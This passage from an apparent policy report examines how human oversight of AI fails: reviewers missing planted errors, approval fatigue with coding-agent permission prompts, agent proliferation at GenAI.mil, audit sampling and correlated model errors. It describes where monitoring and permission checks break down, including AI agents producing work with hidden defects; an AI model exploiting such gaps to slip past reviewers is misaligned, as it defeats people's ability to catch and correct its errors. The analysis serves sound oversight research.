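| 1 hour, to read a sixty-page file | 10,000 | 1,429 |

Some evidence supports the assumption that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the average patent they grant is less likely to be valid. The results were more mixed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments (38 of 560), whether or not the pathologists were under time pressure, but time pressure made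 the resulting errors larger. A fall from 60% to 30% is therefore plausible, but no experiment has established it for work like the agency's.

### Do experts notice wrong advice?

Most of the good evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and count how many doctors notice. The task closest to the agency's is probably the one in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. For each of these, 13 to 15 doctors failed to address the problem adequately, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*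 likewise reports that at least 13 doctors missed each error. These rates are rough because they are based on only four errors, but they are close to the lower rate in the agency's calculation.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital would accept from a real product, and no real patients were at stake.

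AI advice can still improve decisions on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions. The physicians answered each question alone, then read an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

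The sources had a mixed effect. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the AI kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the page references in the agency's summaries, because an officer may treat a reference as independent confirmation even though the AI chose which page to cite.

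Some studies have found better results from human review. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, ran a small randomised trial at a Japanese hospital in which eight doctors edited AI drafts and nine wrote the same documents from scratch. The edited documents were better in most respects than those written from scratch, and the unedited AI drafts were the worst. But editing took about as long as writing. Doctors who edited spent about a minute less on each discharge summary and about a minute more on each referral letter, and neither difference was statistically significant.

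*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, which is evidence that the doctors weren't copying its output wholesale. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial doesn't show how many the doctors would have caught.

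According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so omissions are likely to be among the hardest errors for reviewers to catch.

### Overseers and discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Of the participants, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.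 The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change the results. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians.

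Participants overrode the AI so often that Gaudeul and colleagues call the behavior algorithm aversion. The more useful lesson for an agency is that a high override rate is not evidence of good oversight, because these overrides did not remove the AI's bias.

Participants had a reason to accept the bias. They earned money when the applicant they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Real employers may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

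### Rare errors and repeated approvals

An AI system can become harder to oversee as it improves, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though they knew the 10% figure in advance. Serious errors are even rarer at the benefits agency, where they appear in only 2% of the summaries.

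Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. When the researchers combined seven students' judgements by majority vote, the miss rate went up. If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability p, the majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. The agency could avoid this trap by letting any one reviewer send a summary back. But that doubles the cost and produces more false alarms, and a second reviewer, like a second filter, adds little if both miss the same errors.

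Attention can also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had seen a single correct task in between. These numbers are too small to give precise rates. The agency's reviewers would go much longer between serious faults, seeing an average of 49 acceptable summaries for every seriously faulty one. Participants also often expressed high confidence after missing a defect, so an agency can't find out how well its reviewers are doing by asking them.

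The largest test of repeated approval comes from coding agents, which traditionally ask the user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% figure doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the commands may have been safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command.

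Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 1,053 commands, testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic makes the automated check and published these figures to explain why it was becoming the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But if people approve a dangerous command that is visible in the request itself after an hour of clicking through requests, there is little reason to expect them to notice that a summary has left out a fact. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

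### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argued before most of these experiments that oversight rules can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some protect officials' discretion to override an algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, they share two flaws.

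People can't do the job that human oversight policies give them, and this leads to a second problem. A government may hesitate to use an unreliable algorithm in decisions about people's lives, but a rule that requires human oversight makes the algorithm look acceptable, so the agency goes ahead. When the algorithm makes a mistake and the overseer misses it, the overseer gets the blame. The rule gives more protection to the vendor that built the algorithm and the managers who bought it.

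This could happen at the benefits agency. The officer's name is on the approval of a faulty summary, but the claimant's file may not mention the decision to hire 20 reviewers instead of 72.

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review both.

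Experiments since 2021 mostly support Green's first claim. The Japanese hospital trial, where reviewers had time and could edit freely, is an exception. The second claim is about politics and institutions, and no experiment has tested it. Blame doesn't have to fall on the reviewer. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, wants agencies to keep human oversight but also to face enforceable accountability for the AI they use. This would address the shifting of blame but wouldn't make reviewers better at finding errors.

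### Replies that researchers have tested

The usual reply to Green is that poor oversight can be improved. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, with modest results.

Some of the strongest evidence is for improving the interface. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three cases contained serious planted errors. About half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The agency could try something similar, but a green light might make matters worse if all the models overlook the same kind of fact. Explanations have done less well. *AI Consilium*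 (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

Training alone is not enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed advice still had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those who received sound advice. The trial can't establish whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people's choices reflected the bias of simulated AI recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own implicit bias.

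Practice with feedback seems more promising for rare errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Participants received feedback on a separate set of images. When 20% of those images were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled ones. When half were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

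The researchers asked people for a probability instead of a yes or no, combined nine answers, and corrected the result statistically. This reduced misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for a simple vote, with about 3% false alarms. Nine reviewers per summary would be far too expensive for the agency, but it could keep adding summaries with a fact removed, like those in its test of officers, to the reviewers' queue and tell them afterwards which ones they had missed. This would give them practice, as long as no planted error reached a real decision.

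Another proposal is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved doctors' diagnoses more than conventional resources did, but working with the AI wasn't clearly better than using the AI alone. The physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, and they still abandoned correct answers in 15 of the 23 cases where the AI was wrong and its sources looked convincing. At the agency, judging independently would also require the officer to read the whole file before the summary.

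The last common reply is to review only the doubtful cases. This depends on how well a system identifies its own likely errors, which ordinary accuracy scores don't measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system but only 29.6% from the other. If the agency had 10,000 summaries and each review took three minutes, it would need 28 reviewers for the first system and 22 for the second. A benefits agency would want far more than 76% reliability, so it would need more reviewers than this.

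Chohlas-Wood used public records from 2022 to 2024 to simulate selective review for SNAP. One method sent reviewers to the cases that a statistical model rated most likely to contain an error. Another also used an AI system that read the file and flagged specific discrepancies. Under the main assumptions, review using the statistical model alone cost about seven times as much as review using both.

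That advantage rests on assumptions about an AI system that nobody has yet tested on SNAP files. The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags would be real, and that a reviewer would need five minutes per flag. It also assumed that searching one part of a case without a flag would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. Chohlas-Wood found the advantage across a wide range of other values, but under any of them the AI would miss a job that an applicant never disclosed, because the file contains nothing to flag. In the combined method, reviewers checked only the flags in a flagged case, so they would miss any other error in it. An agency that adopted selective review would still need to check some unflagged cases at random.

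### The October 2026 disagreement

US officials disagreed publicly about this problem at a technology conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said the department no longer had the staff or contractors to keep a human in the loop.

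Rojas proposed letting AI agents do the work and report back, provided each agent had "minimal privileges, minimal role". The agency would also need a strong risk management framework, an analysis of its networks, and a protected zone between its internal systems and the outside world. It would then monitor the networks and tools continuously. Rojas also wanted more regulation of AI, and compared it to railways and nuclear energy.

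Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop and said the security threat from AI was real. Phogat compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences".

Rojas is right that a requirement to review everything means little without the staff to do it. Rojas's alternative also suits the work of an IT security lead. Limited permissions can stop an agent from deleting a database, and network monitoring can detect one that copies files to an outside server. But neither would detect an incomplete summary, which is the most likely error in decisions about people, where Rojas's plan would replace approval with this kind of supervision.

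Phogat's position keeps somebody responsible, but it doesn't give reviewers more time. Twenty reviewers spending three minutes on each summary can check 2,800 a day. If the benefits agency can't hire more people, it could limit itself to that number of AI summaries and have officers read the remaining files without AI, at least until it has tested a quicker check on its own files. The agency would then lose much of the time savings it hoped for, and managers who had already promised those savings would probably resist.

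## What happens when uses multiply faster than assessments?

An organisation can limit how much AI output its reviewers have to check, but it has less control over how many different uses its staff invent. Each new use may need its own scope, profile and tests. The US defence department's GenAI.mil shows how quickly new uses can make any list of them incomplete.

### How GenAI.mil grew

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), when about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. Less than two months later, DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported more than a million unique users on the platform. The total reached 1.5 million by June, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham,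 2026) reported the latest figure in September.

That figure is hard to reconcile with another from the same week. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official, James Mazol, as saying that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day. Mazol's total was probably out of date, because *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported almost the same number in early July. The half-million figure is more useful for judging how much work depends on the platform. An advertisement, Google Public Sector's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, claims 1.7 million daily users, apparently counting everyone who has tried the service as a daily user.

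In March 2026 the Department of War added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build AI agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that the tool was available to all 3 million personnel, who could share their agents with colleagues for immediate use. The most widely repeated counts of these agents come from advertising. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google Public Sector, gives 40,000 in the first week and more than half a million since.

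Better sources support the general scale. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) cites an official who said staff had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks. By the end of June, CDAO (2026) was reporting "hundreds of thousands". Many of these agents probably get little use. In April staff were starting about 180,000 agent sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent, and a single popular agent can account for thousands of sessions.

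### Why 378 use cases and 2 million users don't compare

The department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. Dividing 2 million users by that count would be meaningless, because ten thousand people who draft emails might share one use case, while one analyst might have six. The count also covers the whole department, including systems such as Maven that are unrelated to drafting emails, and it predates Agent Designer. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher.

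Even if only one in a hundred of the agents built by mid-April served a distinct purpose, staff would have created about 1,030 new uses in five weeks, nearly three times the department's entire list. A use appears on such a list only if somebody reports it, and staff can build an agent without reporting anything. Even a listed use may not have been assessed. The department also had trouble counting before GenAI.mil, and GAO recommended a better inventory process in March 2022.

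Officials mostly describe the platform as ordinary office software. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, compares the platform's rules to those for a web browser, which staff may use freely as long as they obey certain prohibitions. Michael said 50,000 people, about 3% of users at the time, had signed up for training and there was still a waiting list. When asked about agents, the official who spoke to Breaking Defense pointed to the security authorisation, which covers how the platform handles data but not whether an agent's work is correct.

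DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) describes how one use began. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, recalls telling a short-staffed team to use the platform for a report to Congress. A week later, the team returned with what it called its best report in five years. It may have been, but the team was judging its own work, and Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains. Checking the report's claims against its sources would have given Congress better evidence.

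### What the auditors found

GAO examined the department's Responsible AI programme in October 2026. CDAO writes the guidance and policy, while the military services and defence agencies carry them out, provide the staff and name their own Responsible AI leads. This arrangement makes sense because an Air Force maintenance unit knows its own work better than a central office does. But it depends on the central office to spread lessons between units and notice shared problems.

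The main forum for doing so had lapsed. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting other components' practices while building its own governance structure.

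CDAO's Responsible AI Division was also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. CDAO told the auditors it was unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved CDAO from the deputy secretary's direct supervision to the research and engineering branch, whose leaders were among the strongest promoters of GenAI.mil. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

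Filling the vacancies would help with guidance and coordination, but it wouldn't make individual reviews possible. If each employee works 1,600 hours a year, three people have about 13 hours for each of the 378 use cases and less than three minutes for each of the 103,000 agents. Ten people would have about nine minutes per agent.

GAO also asked ten components about one use case each. EconoTimes reports that seven said somebody would continuously monitor the outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four had not identified operational risks. Four said no requirements for the use matched the department's Responsible AI principles. The sample is too small to represent the department, and the survey ended in August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened. But offices that couldn't answer these questions about a single selected use are unlikely to have answers for agents their staff built recently.

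The problem may soon be harder to study from outside. Mazol said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, so new uses there could start with even less support. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but both remained open in late October. GAO's earlier recommendation that the department finish defining and identifying its AI workforce was also open.

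### Five ways to oversee many uses

An organisation that can't assess every use still has several ways to control them:

| Approach | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permit by default, with excluded uses | Writing the exclusions and training staff | Harmful uses that nobody thought to exclude |
| Permit only listed uses | Delays to harmless work, and staff to approve requests | Work that staff describe as a listed use, or move to private accounts |
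| Register each agent with an owner | Time to fill in and update the register | Uses in an ordinary chat window, and agents whose purpose changes |
| Discover uses from logs | Privacy, storage and analysis | What people do with the output, and anything outside the platform |
| Scale review to risk | Someone to classify each use | Uses with the wrong classification, and low-risk uses that fail together |

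GenAI.mil is close to the first approach, which takes the least effort and suits memo drafting. But exclusions work best for conduct that managers can recognise in advance, such as uploading prohibited data. The benefits agency could ban AI decisions on disability claims and still miss an officer who relies on an AI summary without opening the file.

A list of permitted uses requires staff to ask before starting anything not on it. This is reasonable where nearly any mistake would be serious, but in a large office it would create a queue for tasks as harmless as shortening an email. A single entry on a list can also cover very different tasks. "Drafting correspondence", for example, could include both an invitation to a meeting and a letter refusing someone's benefits.

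Registration would show what AI is running, who owns it and whether it complies with the rules, which are the questions posed in ServiceNow's *Why the DOW’s 100,000 agents need an AI Control Tower*, an advertisement for oversight software. If each of the 103,000 agents needed a five-minute form, staff would spend about 8,600 hours on forms, many of them for agents that one person used once. An organisation could avoid most of this work by requiring registration only when someone shares an agent or connects it to records about individuals. When the owner leaves, the platform should suspend the agent until somebody else accepts responsibility for it.

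Logs can reveal uses that nobody registered. Suppose the benefits agency's 20,000 staff write 200,000 prompts a day, and one prompt in a thousand belongs to an unreported use that affects claims. The chance of seeing at least one such prompt in a random sample of n is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 prompts. At a minute each, that is 50 hours of reading, though the same sample can reveal many other uses of similar size. A use that accounts for one prompt in 100,000 would require a sample of about 300,000, and it could still be the most harmful one in the building.

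The people reading those prompts would see claimants' medical details and perhaps an employee's question about their own illness. An automated system could sort the prompts into topics and show the reviewers only totals. It would normally hide very small groups so that no one could identify individuals, but this would also hide the rarest uses. Heavy monitoring might also drive staff to personal accounts, where the agency would have no logs. The agency should therefore tell staff what it reads and why, limit who can open a full conversation, and keep the search for new uses separate from performance reviews.

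Logs and registration work better together. Suppose the register contains 100 uses that affect claimants, and a log sample reveals 60 such uses, of which only 15 are registered. If the sample is representative, the register covers about a quarter of them, and the estimated total is

100 × 60 / 15 = 400

Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones they catch later. The estimate is likely to be low here, because popular uses are easier to find in the logs and probably more likely to be registered. Managers would still learn from it that about 300 uses were missing, which the register alone could not show.

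Most organisations would probably do best to permit private drafting by default, require an owner for shared agents, search the logs for unregistered uses and reserve full assessments for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Risk-based review has the weakness seen in the US civilian inventories, where agencies classify their own uses. An independent reviewer can check such classifications against a sample of the logs.

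### The cost of sampling every use

Auditing a sample saves a great deal of work when one use produces a large volume of output. Suppose an organisation wants to be 95% confident that a use has an error rate below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen outputs would be 0.99ⁿ. The organisation needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or equivalently n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

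It must therefore check 299 outputs and find none wrong. This number is almost the same whether the use produces 100,000 or 10 million outputs a year, so sampling remains feasible as output grows, unlike approving every item.

A sample doesn't solve the problem of growing numbers of uses. For 500 uses, the organisation needs

500 × 299 = 149,500

checks. At ten minutes each, they would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for 16 people, and the organisation would have to repeat many of them after a major model update. It can't save the effort by drawing 299 outputs from all 500 uses together, because a good average could hide a use that fails constantly.

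The 95% confidence from the 149,500 checks applies to each use separately, so if all 500 uses had an error rate of exactly 1%, about 25 would pass by luck. To limit the chance of even one such pass to 5%, the organisation would need 917 clean checks per use, or 458,500 in total. The test also fails many good systems. A use with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 checks without an error. To pass such uses more often, the organisation would need larger samples and a rule that allows a few errors.

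Different standards for different risks reduce the work. Suppose 50 of the uses affect individuals and keep the 1% limit, while the other 450 have a limit of 5%, which requires only 59 clean checks each. The total becomes

50 × 299 + 450 × 59 = 41,500

or 72% fewer checks. Combining closely related uses in one scope can reduce it further.

### Failures that no single assessment finds

An organisation could assess all 500 uses properly and still miss risks that arise from the connections between them. Suppose each use has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given month. If the failures are independent, about five uses fail in a typical month, and managers can deal with them. If all the uses depend on one model and fail only when it does, none fail in 99 months out of 100 and all 500 fail in the other month. Both cases average five failures a month, and assessing each use separately would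 give the same 1% in both.

GenAI.mil relied on Google's Gemini until 31 August 2026, when the department added ChatGPT and Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said the department wanted to avoid depending on one vendor. Using several suppliers protects well against an outage or a contract dispute, but less well against mistakes if the models tend to make the same ones.

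Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and a benchmark's official answers can be mistaken. But an organisation shouldn't assume that a second model will catch the first one's errors.

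Shared errors matter most to people who need several chances. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model in the same way and it makes the same errors each time, the chance is one in ten. An audit of any one employer would find the same 10% error rate in both situations.

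*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this pattern. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, every available commercial model failed on some of the same people. Improving individual models rarely reduced these shared failures. The systems studied predate today's general-purpose assistants and did simpler tasks, so the size of the effect may have changed.

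A shared model can still be the better choice. If one model wrongly rejected only 2% of qualified applicants, five employers who adopted it would make a fifth as many mistakes as they did when each wrongly rejected 10%. But all five would wrongly reject the same 2%, who would have nowhere else to apply. The employers could keep most of the benefit by giving rejected applicants a review that doesn't use the model. The benefits agency has a similar reason to keep its AI summaries out of appeals.

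Harms can also add up without any shared error. Suppose each of 450 low-risk uses misleads 20 people a year about something minor, such as an opening time or a missing form. No single use would justify a full assessment, yet together they would mislead 9,000 people a year, some of whom would miss a deadline and lose money. The agency could detect this by recording complaints and corrections from all teams in one place, along with the model and version involved.

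Finding people who are refused everywhere is harder. The most direct way is to link a person's records across programmes, but that creates a new privacy risk and may be unlawful. The agency could instead write files for invented claimants and run the same files through every use that handles claims. If an invented claimant with handwritten letters did badly in all of them, the testers would see the pattern without opening a real person's records. Somebody would still have to compare results from different teams, and at the defence department the natural choice would be the council that stopped meeting.

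## How can platform evidence be reused when a use case is assessed?

An organisation with 500 uses of one assistant can't test everything about it 500 times, but it could test some properties once and rely on the results in every assessment. As a hypothetical example, if the shared tests take 3,000 hours and checking that the results apply takes 100 hours for each use, the total falls from 1.5 million hours to 53,000. The saving would disappear if the checks took as long as the tests. The checks are necessary because a test result holds only under certain conditions, which engineers call assumptions of use.

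### A guarantee with conditions

Suppose a provider shows that its platform has property G whenever conditions A hold. A use case has its own requirement R, and the deployer can add local measures L. To reuse the provider's evidence, the deployer must show that conditions A hold in its own setting and that G and L together meet R.

For example, a provider might guarantee that at most 0.5% of medical summaries omit a diagnosis, as long as the file is complete, typed and in English. If 3% of the benefits agency's files break at least one of these conditions, the guarantee doesn't cover them. The share of all summaries that omit a diagnosis could then be as high as

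0.03 + 0.97 × 0.005 ≈ 3.5%

which is nearly three times the agency's 1.2% limit for omitted facts. The agency could solve this by having officers read those files without a summary, so that the conditions hold for all the files the assistant receives.

Even then, G would not be enough for R. A disability award may depend on facts other than diagnoses, such as how far the claimant can walk. The agency would have to test for those facts itself, or require officers to look them up in the file.

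In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues define a contract as a pair of assumptions and guarantees. Their "strong" contracts must hold in every system a component is meant for, while "weak" contracts hold only in some. Weak contracts would suit general-purpose platforms. For example, a provider could publish separate omission rates for typed and handwritten files, and each deployer could use the rate for the kind of file it handles.

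### Car parts without a car

Car makers already reuse safety evidence in this way. A supplier often develops a part before it knows which vehicle the part will go into. The industry's safety standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262), calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The process has four steps:

1. The supplier assumes what a vehicle will require of the part and how the surrounding system will work.
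2. It develops and tests the part under those assumptions.
3. It gives the car maker the part and its documents. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), these include the assumptions of use, the assumptions about the environment, and a safety manual that explains how to integrate, configure and test the part.
4. The car maker checks whether the assumptions are true of its own vehicle. If one is false, it has to change the vehicle, get a different part or produce new evidence.

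This is difficult even for simple parts. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that one of them advised on. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle plus one for each front wheel, or motors for the rear wheels only. The effects of a motor cutting out may differ greatly between these designs, so the supplier has to analyse them all. McDermid and colleagues found this harder than analysing one actual car.

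### Inherited controls

US government information security has a similar arrangement. NIST's *control inheritance* entry describes a system that is protected by controls that somebody else develops, implements, assesses, authorises and monitors. When several systems inherit the same control, NIST calls it a *common control*. The benefits agency could inherit the platform's encryption, for instance. According to *tailoring baseline security controls*, part of an older edition of NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, a system that inherits a control doesn't need to implement it again.

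Some controls are hybrid, meaning the platform provider and the agency each do part of the work. Misuse monitoring would be hybrid if the platform raised alerts and the agency's staff investigated them. The provider could then have excellent evidence for its part even if nobody at the agency read the alerts.

The *security control designations* part of the same catalogue states that common controls may need greater confidence because they affect more than one system. The same applies to an AI platform's filters, since every use case inherits them.

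Inheritance suits encryption, which protects a memo and a medical file in the same way, but not the quality of a summary.

### Where the precedents fit AI badly

Nobody can list everything that staff will paste into a chat window, whereas a motor's supplier can list the voltages, temperatures and mountings the motor must withstand. Narrowing the scope makes the inputs easier to list, since "complete medical files for new disability claims" is a much smaller set than "documents", but medical files still vary in ways no list of conditions will fully capture.

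Updates also make platform evidence harder to reuse. A car maker knows which version of a part it has fitted, but the provider of a hosted model can replace the model overnight. Change is somewhat less of a problem with inherited controls because somebody has to keep monitoring them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly calls for safety cases that cover an AI system's whole life, not just the decision to deploy it. A deployer can maintain such a safety case only if the provider announces changes or lets customers stay on a fixed version for a while.

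Finally, some assumptions are impossible to check. A provider might assume that "users review all output before relying on it", but the agency can't show that its officers always do so, and reviewers often miss errors even when they try. If the assumption is false, the guarantee doesn't help the agency, even though the provider hasn't broken it. A more useful assumption would be that reviewers catch at least half of planted errors, because the agency could test it.

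The list of assumptions may also be incomplete. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that an assessor use an assurance case to check whether the manufacturer has considered everything relevant about the setting, and whether the supplier has done the same for how its component will be integrated. In AI, the supplier usually doesn't know the setting and the deployer doesn't know the component, so they would have to work on the list together.

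### From upstream tests to a whole-system argument

McDermid and colleagues want to connect "upstream" tests of a general model with "downstream" analysis of its use. They accept that the two are used to answer different questions. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it may touch frail people. For the same robot in a factory, the most important control may be a way to turn off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

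Their proposed link is a list of general ways models fail, which analysts would translate into specific failures in each setting. For example, models do worse on data unlike their training data. For a self-driving car trained in France and used in Germany, analysts would ask whether the road signs differ in appearance or size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

Safety engineers already use prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" to find failures. At the benefits agency, these might suggest a missing fact, an invented fact, a summary too long to read, and a fact about a different patient. McDermid and colleagues call extending this method to general-purpose AI speculative, but an agency could try it in an afternoon.

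A list of failures still has to become an argument that the whole system is safe. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure for one. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded: the argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy, joins social and technical evidence, and follows established safety practice. It has four linked parts:

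| Part of the argument | Question at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Who gains from faster decisions, and who bears the risk of a wrongful refusal? |
| Whole system | Do the officers, files, software and appeals together keep that risk acceptable? |
| Model trained for a specific purpose | If the agency uses one, does it meet the requirements that the system places on it? |
| General-purpose model | Which dangerous capabilities does it have, and what controls them? |

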